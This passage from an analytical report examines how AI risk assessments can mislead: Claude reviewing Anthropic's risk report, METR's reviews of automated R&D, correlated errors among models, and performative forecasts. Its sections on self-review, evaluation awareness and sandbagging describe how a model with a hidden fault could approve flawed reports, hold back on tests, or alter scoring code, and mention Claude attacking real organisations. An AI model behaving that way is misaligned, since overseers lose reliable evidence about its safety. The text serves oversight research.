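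Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to the review before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expect different terms in future. An outside reviewer with access to the report and the records could make both Claude's comparison and METR's.

### What outside reviewers dispute about automated research

METR has had much deeper access to Anthropic's work on automated R&D. The worry is that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that safety measures cannot keep pace.

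In May, METR (2026) published a review of the R&D section of the February report, which dealt with the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would automate research with catastrophic results. It also wrote an updated review covering changes that Anthropic planned to make. METR had access to five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence.

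In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with the August report that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These views are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Crossing a threshold unnoticed is still a serious failure, since the precautions tied to it would start late.

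METR's investigation for this review lasted 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of the evidence, which included scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR estimated that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate was based partly on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

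Anthropic had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's figure does not directly contradict this, because it describes a later date and covers all the acceleration, only a majority of which METR attributes to AI. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 60 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.6 times the old rate. Whether that crosses a threshold depends on whether the threshold refers to the total pace or to AI's contribution, and the estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.6 from 2. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed.

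Access changed what the outsiders believed. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. METR reported that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is still not confident about them. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a technical document published with the model, Anthropic had cited earlier testing by METR as consistent with a low R&D risk. Anthropic also described the model's effect on research as in line with current trends, which is less reassuring if the trend has doubled.

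The public cannot check most of this. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. That right is valuable, but a reader who wants to know why METR thinks the threshold may have been crossed must still trust METR for part of the answer. Claude raised the same problem about a single incident in its third criticism.

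### Models that rate their own work or repair their own tests

A model can also help assess itself by supplying measurements. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's AI research Claude does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of this work Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The company acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings.

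AI judges can favour their own output, so Claude might give itself too much credit. Suppose the rater recognises 90 per cent of the tasks that Claude led and wrongly credits Claude with 15 per cent of the others. If Claude really led 15 per cent of the tasks, the measured share would be

0.90 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.26

This is the published figure, and it would overstate Claude's role by nearly three-quarters. But the February figure is evidence against an error that large. A rater that wrongly credited Claude with 15 per cent of other people's tasks would have reported a share of about 15 per cent in February even if Claude had led no tasks. If the same model used the same rules in both months, its rate of false credit in February must have been below about 1 per cent. A constant bias therefore would not easily explain the steep rise.

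A bias that changes over time is harder to rule out. A newer model might rate more generously, or tasks might have become harder to classify as people and Claude worked together more closely. Anthropic could test for this by rescoring the February tasks with the August rater and asking staff to rate a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings.

It is also unclear which way a biased rater would lean, because a high score could alarm regulators or impress investors. In the safety review, however, a model protecting its own position would have an obvious reason to approve.

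Human ratings can't be treated as ground truth here either. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR's estimate for overall progress is a factor of about two. Individual productivity differs from the pace of research, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait days for an experiment. Even so, nobody could infer METR's estimate from the self-reports, which METR calls challenging to interpret.

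People already use the index in arguments about policy. One commentator, Benjamin Todd, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Any drift in the ratings would shift those dates. METR's investigators were told that most of the acceleration still came from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work, so leading the research does not mean Claude would do it alone.

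Models can affect their own assessment even when they give no opinion. Anthropic reportedly used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it. This is an ordinary use of a good programming model, but some repairs change scores. For example, if a model passes 60 of 100 runs and 20 of the failures exceeded a time limit, a repair that discards those 20 runs raises the pass rate from 60% to 75%, whether it was an honest mistake or sabotage. A person or an unrelated model could review each change to the scoring code. Evaluators could also run the old and new code on the same stored transcripts, so that any difference in the results would come from the repair.

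### How much a favourable review is worth

A reader who cannot see Anthropic's internal records has to treat Claude's approval as testimony. Its value depends on how often Claude would approve a sound assessment compared with an unsound one.

Suppose a reader is 90 per cent confident that an assessment is sound before seeing any review, and that a sound assessment has a 0.9 chance of getting a favourable one. If *u* is the chance that an unsound assessment also gets one, Bayes' rule gives

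P(sound | favourable) = (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × u)

With *u* at 0.3, confidence rises to about 96 per cent. But the reviewer may share the fault that made the assessment unsound. For instance, Anthropic's staff and Claude might both wrongly regard a behaviour as harmless because Claude learned its standards from Anthropic. If that raises *u* to 0.6, confidence rises only to about 93 per cent.

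| Chance that an unsound assessment gets a favourable review | Confidence after a favourable review | Confidence after an unfavourable review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.8% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 96.4% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 93.1% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 90.0% | 90% |

The shared fault lowers the chance that the assessment is sound from 96 to 93 per cent, and nearly doubles the chance that it is unsound, from 3.6 to 6.9 per cent. For a catastrophic risk, the chance that it is unsound is the figure that matters. In the bottom row, the reviewer approves nine assessments in ten whether or not they are sound, so the review provides no evidence of soundness or unsoundness.

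A single value of *u* also hides a worse problem. An assessment can be unsound because staff made an ordinary mistake, or because the model has a hidden fault and would conceal it. Suppose the 10 per cent chance of unsoundness consists of 8 points for ordinary mistakes and 2 for a concealed fault. The model approves 20 per cent of drafts with ordinary mistakes, but 95 per cent of drafts that overlook its own concealed fault. The overall chance of a favourable review is then

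0.9 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.845

After such a review, the probability of an ordinary mistake falls from 8 per cent to about 1.9 per cent (0.016 / 0.845). The probability of a concealed fault rises slightly, from 2 per cent to about 2.2 per cent (0.019 / 0.845), because a model with a concealed fault is slightly more likely than average to approve. The numbers are invented, and only the direction of the changes matters. Claude's approval can be good evidence that Anthropic copied its records correctly without being evidence that Claude is safe.

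METR's verdicts are testimony too when the evidence behind them is redacted. METR could be wrong, and it has reasons to stay on good terms with the company that grants it access. But a hidden fault in Claude would not make METR's staff want to conceal it. Their approval can therefore lower the most important probability here, that Claude has such a fault, if they have evidence that could reveal it.

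### Why specific criticisms are worth more

When Claude calls a section candid, the reader has only its word for that, but someone at Anthropic can check the logs if Claude reports that a data mechanism failed repeatedly. Once they confirm the failures, the conclusion no longer depends on Claude's honesty, since even a dishonest reviewer can point out a real fault.

People outside Anthropic cannot read the logs, but the company has said that the criticisms were fair. This is better evidence than its agreement with praise would have been, because a company has little reason to admit to a nonexistent fault in its own safety report. The third criticism is harder to assess from outside, because nobody can judge how informative the redacted incident was without seeing it. An evaluator with access to the incident could judge this quickly.

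A self-interested reviewer also has something to lose by criticizing, which is a further reason to take its criticism seriously. But a clever reviewer might mention two or three tolerable faults to make its general approval more believable. Claude's criticisms therefore support changes to the parts of the report they concern, but are not evidence that the rest is sound.

Knowing what Claude missed would be most useful, and experimenters could measure some of that. They could take copies of past drafts, insert one serious error into each, place the contradicting evidence in the internal records, and count how many altered drafts Claude approves. If it approved 6 out of 20, the estimate of *u* would be 0.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.54. In the example above, confidence after a favourable review would then lie between about 94 and 99 per cent.

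A variation could directly measure the effect of the conflict of interest. Claude would review reports about a Claude model half the time, and the other half would use the same draft and records with the names changed to those of a rival's model. If Claude caught 70 per cent of the errors in reports about the rival and 50 per cent in reports about itself, its stake in the verdict would be the obvious explanation. Claude might still realise that the errors were planted and review more carefully than usual, which would weaken the experiment.

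### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

The same weakness affects the tests that the risk reports rely on. Evaluation awareness and sandbagging both make a dangerous model look safer. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and a model that recognises an alignment test may behave better than it would in real use. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, which makes a model look less capable in capability tests than it is.

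Anthropic acknowledges limitations in its August argument, including that evaluation awareness may be more common, and its models better at acting covertly, than it believes. It claims that catastrophic harm from widespread sandbagging would probably be mitigated, but not that sandbagging is impossible.

Anthropic's earlier *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 claims that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, partly because its reliability on complex tasks was limited. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the evidence was generally clearly represented but that some places needed more analysis. The argument from limited reliability weakens as models improve, so Anthropic cannot simply apply it to Claude Mythos 5.

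Evaluation awareness can greatly weaken the evidence a test provides. Suppose a model with a hidden fault would misbehave in 30 per cent of the scenarios it believes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of 20 scenarios, the chance that it behaves well in all of them is 0.7²⁰, or less than 1 in 1,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence that the fault is absent. If it recognises 18, only two scenarios test for the fault, and the chance of a clean record rises to 0.7², or 49 per cent. An assessor who sees only the 20 good results cannot tell the two cases apart. Adding hundreds of scenarios would not help if the model recognised all of them.

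An assessor therefore needs both the model's score and an estimate of how many tests it recognised as tests. Behaviour in real use also provides evidence, because the model has less reason to think it is being tested, though it can still mistake real use for a test. In the cybersecurity incidents, Claude attacked real organisations after being told that it was working in a simulation.

Anthropic also checked whether Claude Opus 4.6 was sandbagging, or hiding its abilities, in dangerous-capability tests. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a model graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from different versions of Opus 4.6 for signs of sandbagging or refusal. He objects that this works only if a sandbagging model mentions the sandbagging in its visible reasoning. As he presents Anthropic's view, such a model might not always mention it but probably would at least sometimes.

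Which of them is right depends on how often a model that holds back reveals it in its reasoning. Suppose a model held back in 20 of the 1,000 transcripts. If it revealed this 10 per cent of the time, the chance that none of the 20 contained any sign would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the check would probably find something. If it revealed this only 1 per cent of the time, that chance would be about 82 per cent. Anthropic's argument is therefore reasonable only if its model often reasons openly about its intentions, and the company cannot tell from the transcripts alone whether it does.

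Claude's review of the August report cannot fix this weakness. Claude compared the draft with the company's records, and those records may look exactly the same whether a model recognised a test without saying so or believed the situation was real.

### Access and control

Self-review has practical advantages that outside reviewers will find hard to match. Claude finished in 24 minutes, so Anthropic could run a similar review on every draft and fix problems before publication. METR's R&D investigation took weeks, and METR could not see a few of the most sensitive records. A company risks much less by showing its secrets to its own model than by showing them to people who may later work for a competitor. In this case Claude also used its access well, disclosing a disagreement among senior staff and criticising a redaction, even though neither made the company look good.

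Anthropic nevertheless chose the reviewer, wrote the question, decided which records Claude could see, and decided whether to publish the answer. A developer with that much control could run a review several times and publish only the most favourable result. If an unsound assessment has a 0.3 chance of a favourable review each time, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one favourable review in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. A sound assessment would almost certainly get at least one too. In the earlier example, a reader who saw the favourable review and knew about the five attempts would be only about 92 per cent confident that the assessment was sound, rather than 96 per cent.

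There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and the review it published was not especially flattering. A company could rule this out by setting the prompt and the number of runs in advance and publishing every result, with any redactions marked.

METR worked under some of the same constraints, since Anthropic could have vetoed its October review. But METR can turn down work if the terms are bad, and its agreement for the R&D assessment let it tell the public when redactions affected its findings. An instance of Claude cannot publish a review that Anthropic withholds. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but The Next Web noted in August that it had not done so. Unless the law requires an audit, the company and the Trust decide whether to have one.

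An outside evaluator could take over some of that control without slowing the review. METR, for example, could write the prompt, run Claude inside Anthropic's systems and receive the output directly, then check the most serious criticisms against the original records. Anthropic could still redact trade secrets before publication, but it could not choose the question or quietly discard an unfavorable answer. The reviewer would still be a Claude model that might have a stake in the verdict, so METR would have to look for concealed faults by other means.

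## Errors that models share with each other and with their users

Agreement between sources is much weaker evidence when their errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same question. Developers train AI models on largely the same books, papers and web pages, so a mistake in those texts can turn up in the answers of many models. An assessor who checks one model's estimate by asking four others can therefore get five similar answers that are all wrong for the same reason.

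### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the informative cases are the questions both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) counts how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed at random |
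|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third test, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and their errors correlated there too.

Shared training may not fully explain why models choose the same wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict. If a question has one tempting wrong option, people who have read nothing in common may all choose it. But tempting options alone cannot explain how closely some pairs of models agree. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

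Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for shared developers and architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They compared only models from different developers, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

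Newer models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), AI judges chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five much weaker open-weight models. The three stronger models all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

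Correlations between models vary more in other studies. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), correlations between five models' failures on 500 calculation problems ranged from 0.38 to 0.65. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 among eight models over 62 tasks, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two that did best. An assessor therefore can't apply one study's correlation to another panel of models or another kind of question.

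Using models from different developers does not reliably make their errors more diverse. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors came from different families, Gemma and Qwen. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. A company that uses a rival's model to judge its own avoids literal self-preference, but the scores may still have much of the same bias.

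A majority vote among models cannot remove an error that most of them share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between different models can be a useful check on reasoning, but concedes that no check based on agreement can flag a problem that every model on the panel gets wrong. In one example, four models all attributed an absorption line to the same feature of hydrogen and gave the same wrong answer.

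### The effective number of sources

Suppose *n* sources are equally accurate, each has an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent errors, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. The effective number of independent sources is the number that would give the same variance:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

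For five panellists with a correlation of 0.8, the effective number is 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. Adding panellists hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, and a thousand panellists with the same correlation count as about 1.25.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) trace the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish in 1965. They applied it to 15 small and medium-sized open-weight models, which estimated quantities that people can only work out roughly. The table compares their results with those of Hossain and colleagues.

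| Panel | Number | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Answers from different small models to estimation questions | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Answers from one small model to estimation questions | 30 | 0.91 | 1.1 |

Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. If the answers had shared no error, averaging would have reduced it by 74 to 79 per cent. Fortuna and Bertalanič then let the models read one another's answers and revise. Three rounds of debate removed 93 per cent of the spread within a team but left the shared error essentially unchanged, so the teams' greater agreement did not make them much more accurate. Simulated Delphi panels may have the same problem, because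 feedback brings the personas' answers closer together but leaves a gap between base models.

One shared error matters particularly for risk assessment. All 15 models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated those above it. If larger models do this too, a panel of them could agree closely on an estimate of a pandemic's death toll that is far too low.

#### Confidence intervals

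The usual confidence interval for a panel's average assumes independent errors, so it is too narrow when the errors are correlated. For example, five simulated experts might estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, each with an error whose standard deviation is 10 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval around their average would be about ±9 points if their errors were independent, but about ±18 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.8.

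In practice the assessor does not know that the standard deviation is 10 and has to estimate it from how much the panellists disagree. An error that all five share doesn't add to their disagreement, so their answers will typically have a standard deviation of only about 10 × √(1 − 0.8), or 4.5 points. The usual calculation then gives an interval of about ±4, but the correct interval is more than four times as wide. The assessor might report 26 to 34 per cent when the evidence supports a range of 12 to 48.

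Shared errors can also create a false difference between two systems. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs of responses and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred one side. On one set of questions, 28 per cent of samples gave a significant result when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but not when it treated each pair as one observation. A company comparing the safety of two models could make the same mistake, which it can avoid by counting transcripts instead of votes.

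#### What the formula leaves out

A correlation measures whether errors rise and fall together from question to question, so it misses any error that is the same on every question. If five models all overstate every probability by 10 points and otherwise err independently, the correlation ρ between their errors is zero, but their average estimate is still 10 points too high.

The formula also treats every pair of sources alike. Hossain and colleagues created cases in which a group of judges with a common weakness failed together. In these cases, the average correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the majority's decisions became less reliable. Adding weak models can also raise the effective number without making the verdict more accurate. Six frontier judges and five open-weight ones had an effective number of 3.8, but their majority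 was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strongest models from different companies.

### Shared errors in forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that already had answers. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro compares with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro describes the three models as a single oracle with noise.

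The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Two people who answered "about 50 per cent" to everything, with small variations of their own, would have errors that correlate at nearly 1, because almost all of each error would come from the outcome. The human range also comes from earlier research, not from these questions. All three models gave probabilities that were too high on average, by between 7 and 14 points, which is a better sign of shared bias.

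Some newer models also make similar forecasts. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the forecasting company Mantic, compared five models on 113 questions. Forecasts from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were close together, while those from Grok 4 and a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting differed more. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own, but removing it from the best five-forecast team lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the other could take its place. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that an assessor with money for one more forecast should buy it from the model that differs most from the others, provided it is about as accurate.

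### Counting one estimate twice

Counting the same evidence twice is an extreme case of correlated error. Suppose an assessor thinks a certain extinction risk is equally likely to be above or below 1 per cent. A careful published study estimates it at 0.4 per cent, a result the assessor considers three times as likely if the true risk is below 1 per cent as if it is above. The odds that the risk is below 1 per cent are now 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. The assessor then asks a language model and gets the same estimate of 0.4 per cent. If the assessor treats this as independent evidence of equal quality, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. But if the study was in the model's training data and the model repeated its estimate, the probability should stay at 75 per cent because the assessor has no new evidence.

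A model may repeat a published figure such as the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, start from a remembered number and adjust it, or absorb the outlook of the people who wrote about the subject. Spiro found some support for this kind of influence. Human forecasters' errors by topic before ChatGPT's launch had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. However, that figure is based on five topics, and both sets of errors are again measured against the same outcomes.

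Several tests can expose a copied estimate.

- Change the form of the question. Most published figures are for 2100, so the usual consistency check works best with an odd date such as 2093, or with a yearly rate. If the model gives 0.4 per cent by 2100 but 3 per cent by 2093, the first number was probably a quotation.
- Remove the names. The assessor describes a hazard by its properties, without its usual label or the names of well-known studies. A large change in the answer shows that the name mattered, but a name can also bring in legitimate knowledge, as the AI agents' names did in the benchmark tests by Lorenz and Fritz.
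- Ask about something published after the training data ended. Lorenz and Fritz chose two of their three human studies partly for this reason. The ice-sheet study was older, so they could not exclude the possibility that the models had seen its results.

The last test is the strongest, but it works only with web search switched off, and a newer model may have been trained on material that an older one was not. It is also hard to apply to a famous risk. For example, an assessor could ask a model to predict the result of an expert survey that is finished but unpublished, but the model may do well by repeating the previous survey's result. A survey on a subject that nobody has surveyed before would be a better test.

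A model that starts from a memorized figure can still answer consistently, so passing these tests does not prove that its estimate is independent. If the estimate closely matches a well-known one, the safest course is to cite the original study and count the two as one estimate. The model's reasoning may still be useful if it includes an argument missing from the study.

### Forecasters with AI assistants

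People who consult models can pick up the same errors, but the main experiment on assisted forecasting had an encouraging result. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant they could consult throughout. One group's assistant followed the principles of good forecasting. A second group's assistant used the same kind of model but was instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group's assistant used a weaker model that did not discuss forecasts or give numbers.

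In the main analysis, both assistants improved accuracy by 24 to 28 per cent over the control group, and the deliberately poor one helped about as much as the good one. One question had a large effect on the results. Without it, the improvement was 41 per cent with the good assistant and 29 per cent with the poor one. Schoenegger and colleagues had expected assistance to make people's answers more alike and so reduce the accuracy of the group's combined forecast, but they found no consistent evidence of this. They also found no consistent evidence that weaker forecasters gained more.

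*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the study does not establish why bad advice helped. People may have ignored the assistant's numbers and used its facts, or their own first guesses may have been so poor that even an overconfident model was an improvement. The second explanation would give a panel of specialists little reason to expect the same benefit. The participants came from an online recruitment site. The study's six questions are also too few to rule out a moderate loss of diversity.

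Spiro looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards the truth. After accounting for that, Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so this result is weak evidence against such an influence. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters and were much more accurate than the models tested.

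Combining human and AI judgements does not always help, even when people work separately. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a contest to predict the success of new ventures. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, and averaging it with the best human's ranking lowered the correlation to 0.67.

### How a model can sway an assessor

Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has already seen. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiment, people watched a wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. A model's estimate at least appears relevant, so an assessor has more reason to stay near it.

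Anchoring on a model's answer can make each expert more accurate but the panel as a whole less accurate. Suppose a model is as accurate as one expert, its errors are independent of the experts' errors, and each of five experts moves halfway towards its answer. The table gives the expected squared error, scaled so that one unaided expert's is 1.

| | Experts' errors independent | Experts' errors correlate at 0.2 |
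|---|---|---|
| One expert, unaided | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One expert, after moving halfway to the model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average of five unaided experts | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Average of five who each moved halfway | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Average of five unaided experts, combined with the model afterwards | 0.17 | 0.26 |

An experiment that scored only individuals would show that assistance halved the error in both columns. The panel's average gets worse in the first column, because the model's error makes up half of everyone's answer and averaging doesn't cancel it. The average improves slightly in the second column, where the experts' shared errors had already made the panel less accurate. In both cases it is better for the experts to answer without the model and for their answers to be combined with the model's at the end. If the model has learned the experts' mistakes from their publications, including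 its answer will improve the result less than the bottom row indicates.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, can pass errors from the user to the model. An assessor who writes "I think the risk is about 1 per cent, do you agree?" may get back their own opinion with better arguments. Treating that answer as independent evidence would count the assessor's opinion twice. To measure the effect, the assessor can ask the same question in separate sessions, stating a belief of 0.1 per cent in half of them and 10 per cent in the rest. If the average answers are 0.3 and 4 per cent respectively, the model's estimate depends mostly on what the user said.

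A model can also change minds by arguing well. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Asking for a donation is very different from arguing about the probability of a pandemic, and specialists may resist arguments in their own field. Still, the finding makes it risky to judge a model's estimate by how convincing its explanation is. Five experts who read the same persuasive but mistaken argument could all shift their estimates in the same direction, and their agreement in later discussion would look like a consensus.

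### Recording human estimates first

The simplest protection is for experts to write down their estimates before they see the model's. Each expert privately records a best guess, a range and the main reasons. Someone then puts the question to the model in a new session, without the experts' answers or any hint of what the assessor expects. The experts then read the model's estimate and reasons, discuss them and revise their own estimates. Delphi and the IDEA protocol already begin with private estimates, so this adds little work.

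Having experts make their own estimates before they see the model's answer keeps most of the possible benefit of assistance, because they can still correct a mistake or use a fact the model found. Some of the benefit may be lost if people become attached to their first answers. The experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues did not test this order, because participants could consult their assistants at any time. A trial could give half of a group the model's answer at the start and the other half the same answer after their first estimates, then compare the two halves' individual estimates and averages.

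Giving experts different evidence can also help. The survey of forecasting agents cites research in which AI agents given different evidence avoided herding and revised their forecasts more substantively than agents that all saw the same material. An assessor could likewise divide a long briefing among human panellists before they meet.

The assessor should publish the experts' estimates from both before and after they saw the model's answer. If the median fell from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, readers can see how much the model influenced the result and ask which argument caused the change. If the assessor publishes only the final 0.5 per cent, it will look like the independent judgement of five people. Even the first estimates may not be fully independent, since experts who use language models every day may already have absorbed a model's view of the subject. The assessor can at least ask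 them whether they have discussed the question with one.

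## Assessments that change the risk they describe

Publishing an assessment can change the hazard it describes. If a health ministry reads that a pandemic is likely and stocks up on vaccines, the pandemic becomes less dangerous, and the estimate may later look too high. A forecast is performative when publishing it changes the probability of the event. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that changing the outcome is sometimes the purpose, as when a doctor predicts an illness to prevent it. Most warnings about catastrophes are also meant to prevent them.

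*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the problem of forecasts that change outcomes to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing a prediction can make it false. In 1954, Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still match it.

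### The only accurate forecast

Suppose a disaster has a 20 per cent chance of happening if nobody takes precautions. A published forecast *f* leads people to take some, and a higher forecast leads them to take more. For forecasts between 0 and 20 per cent, the risk after publication is

r(f) = 0.2 × (1 − 5f) = 0.2 − f

If a forecast of f leads the people who read it to reduce a 20 per cent risk to 0.2 − f, the forecast is accurate only when it equals the risk that remains. That means f = 0.2 − f, which gives 10 per cent.

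| Published forecast | Risk after publication | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 20% | 0% | 0.04 |

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a forecast performatively stable. In their general version, θ stands for a forecasting rule, D(θ) for the pattern of outcomes once people act on that rule, and ℓ for the penalty for errors. A rule θ* is stable if

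θ* = the θ that minimises the expected value of ℓ when outcomes follow D(θ*)

In other words, a forecaster who sees what happened after publication has no reason to change the rule.

Forecasters may never reach the stable point by learning from experience. If they publish 20 per cent, the risk falls to zero. If they then publish zero, people drop their precautions, the risk returns to 20 per cent, and the cycle repeats. If people reacted half as strongly, the forecasts would start at 20, 10, 15 and 12.5 per cent and eventually settle at about 13.3 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated revision converges if the world reacts weakly enough and the penalty for errors has a suitable shape.

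The stable forecast of 10 per cent understates the danger that people would face without precautions. A minister who takes it for the risk of doing nothing will think the danger is half what it is, and may cancel the precautions that halved it. The warning of 20 per cent is also better to publish, because it removes the risk entirely, while the accurate forecast leaves a 1 in 10 chance of disaster. Perdomo shows that a computer can efficiently find forecasts that stay well calibrated even though they influence events, but that these can be poor. In his extreme case, they explain none of the variation in outcomes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases where methods that look for a stable point end up with the worst available score.

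### Scoring a successful warning

The 20 per cent warning was a sound estimate of the danger without precautions, but warnings like it would fail an ordinary calibration check. If forecasters issued 100 such warnings and people heeded them all, none of the disasters would happen, although the forecasts implied about 20. An assessor who chose forecasters by calibration would therefore drop those whose warnings had prevented disasters.

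The Brier score favours the 20 per cent warning, as the table shows, because it rewards forecasters for making the outcome more certain. That happens to help here, but it would be dangerous if certainty meant disaster. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. The more likely the forecast makes a run seem, the more people withdraw:

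r(f) = f − 1.5 × (f − 0.1)(f − 0.6)(f − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would all prove accurate, but a forecaster that wanted the best (lowest) expected Brier score would instead announce that a run was certain. That announcement would raise the chance of a run to about 95 per cent and give an expected score of 0.054, compared with about 0.078 for the best low forecast.

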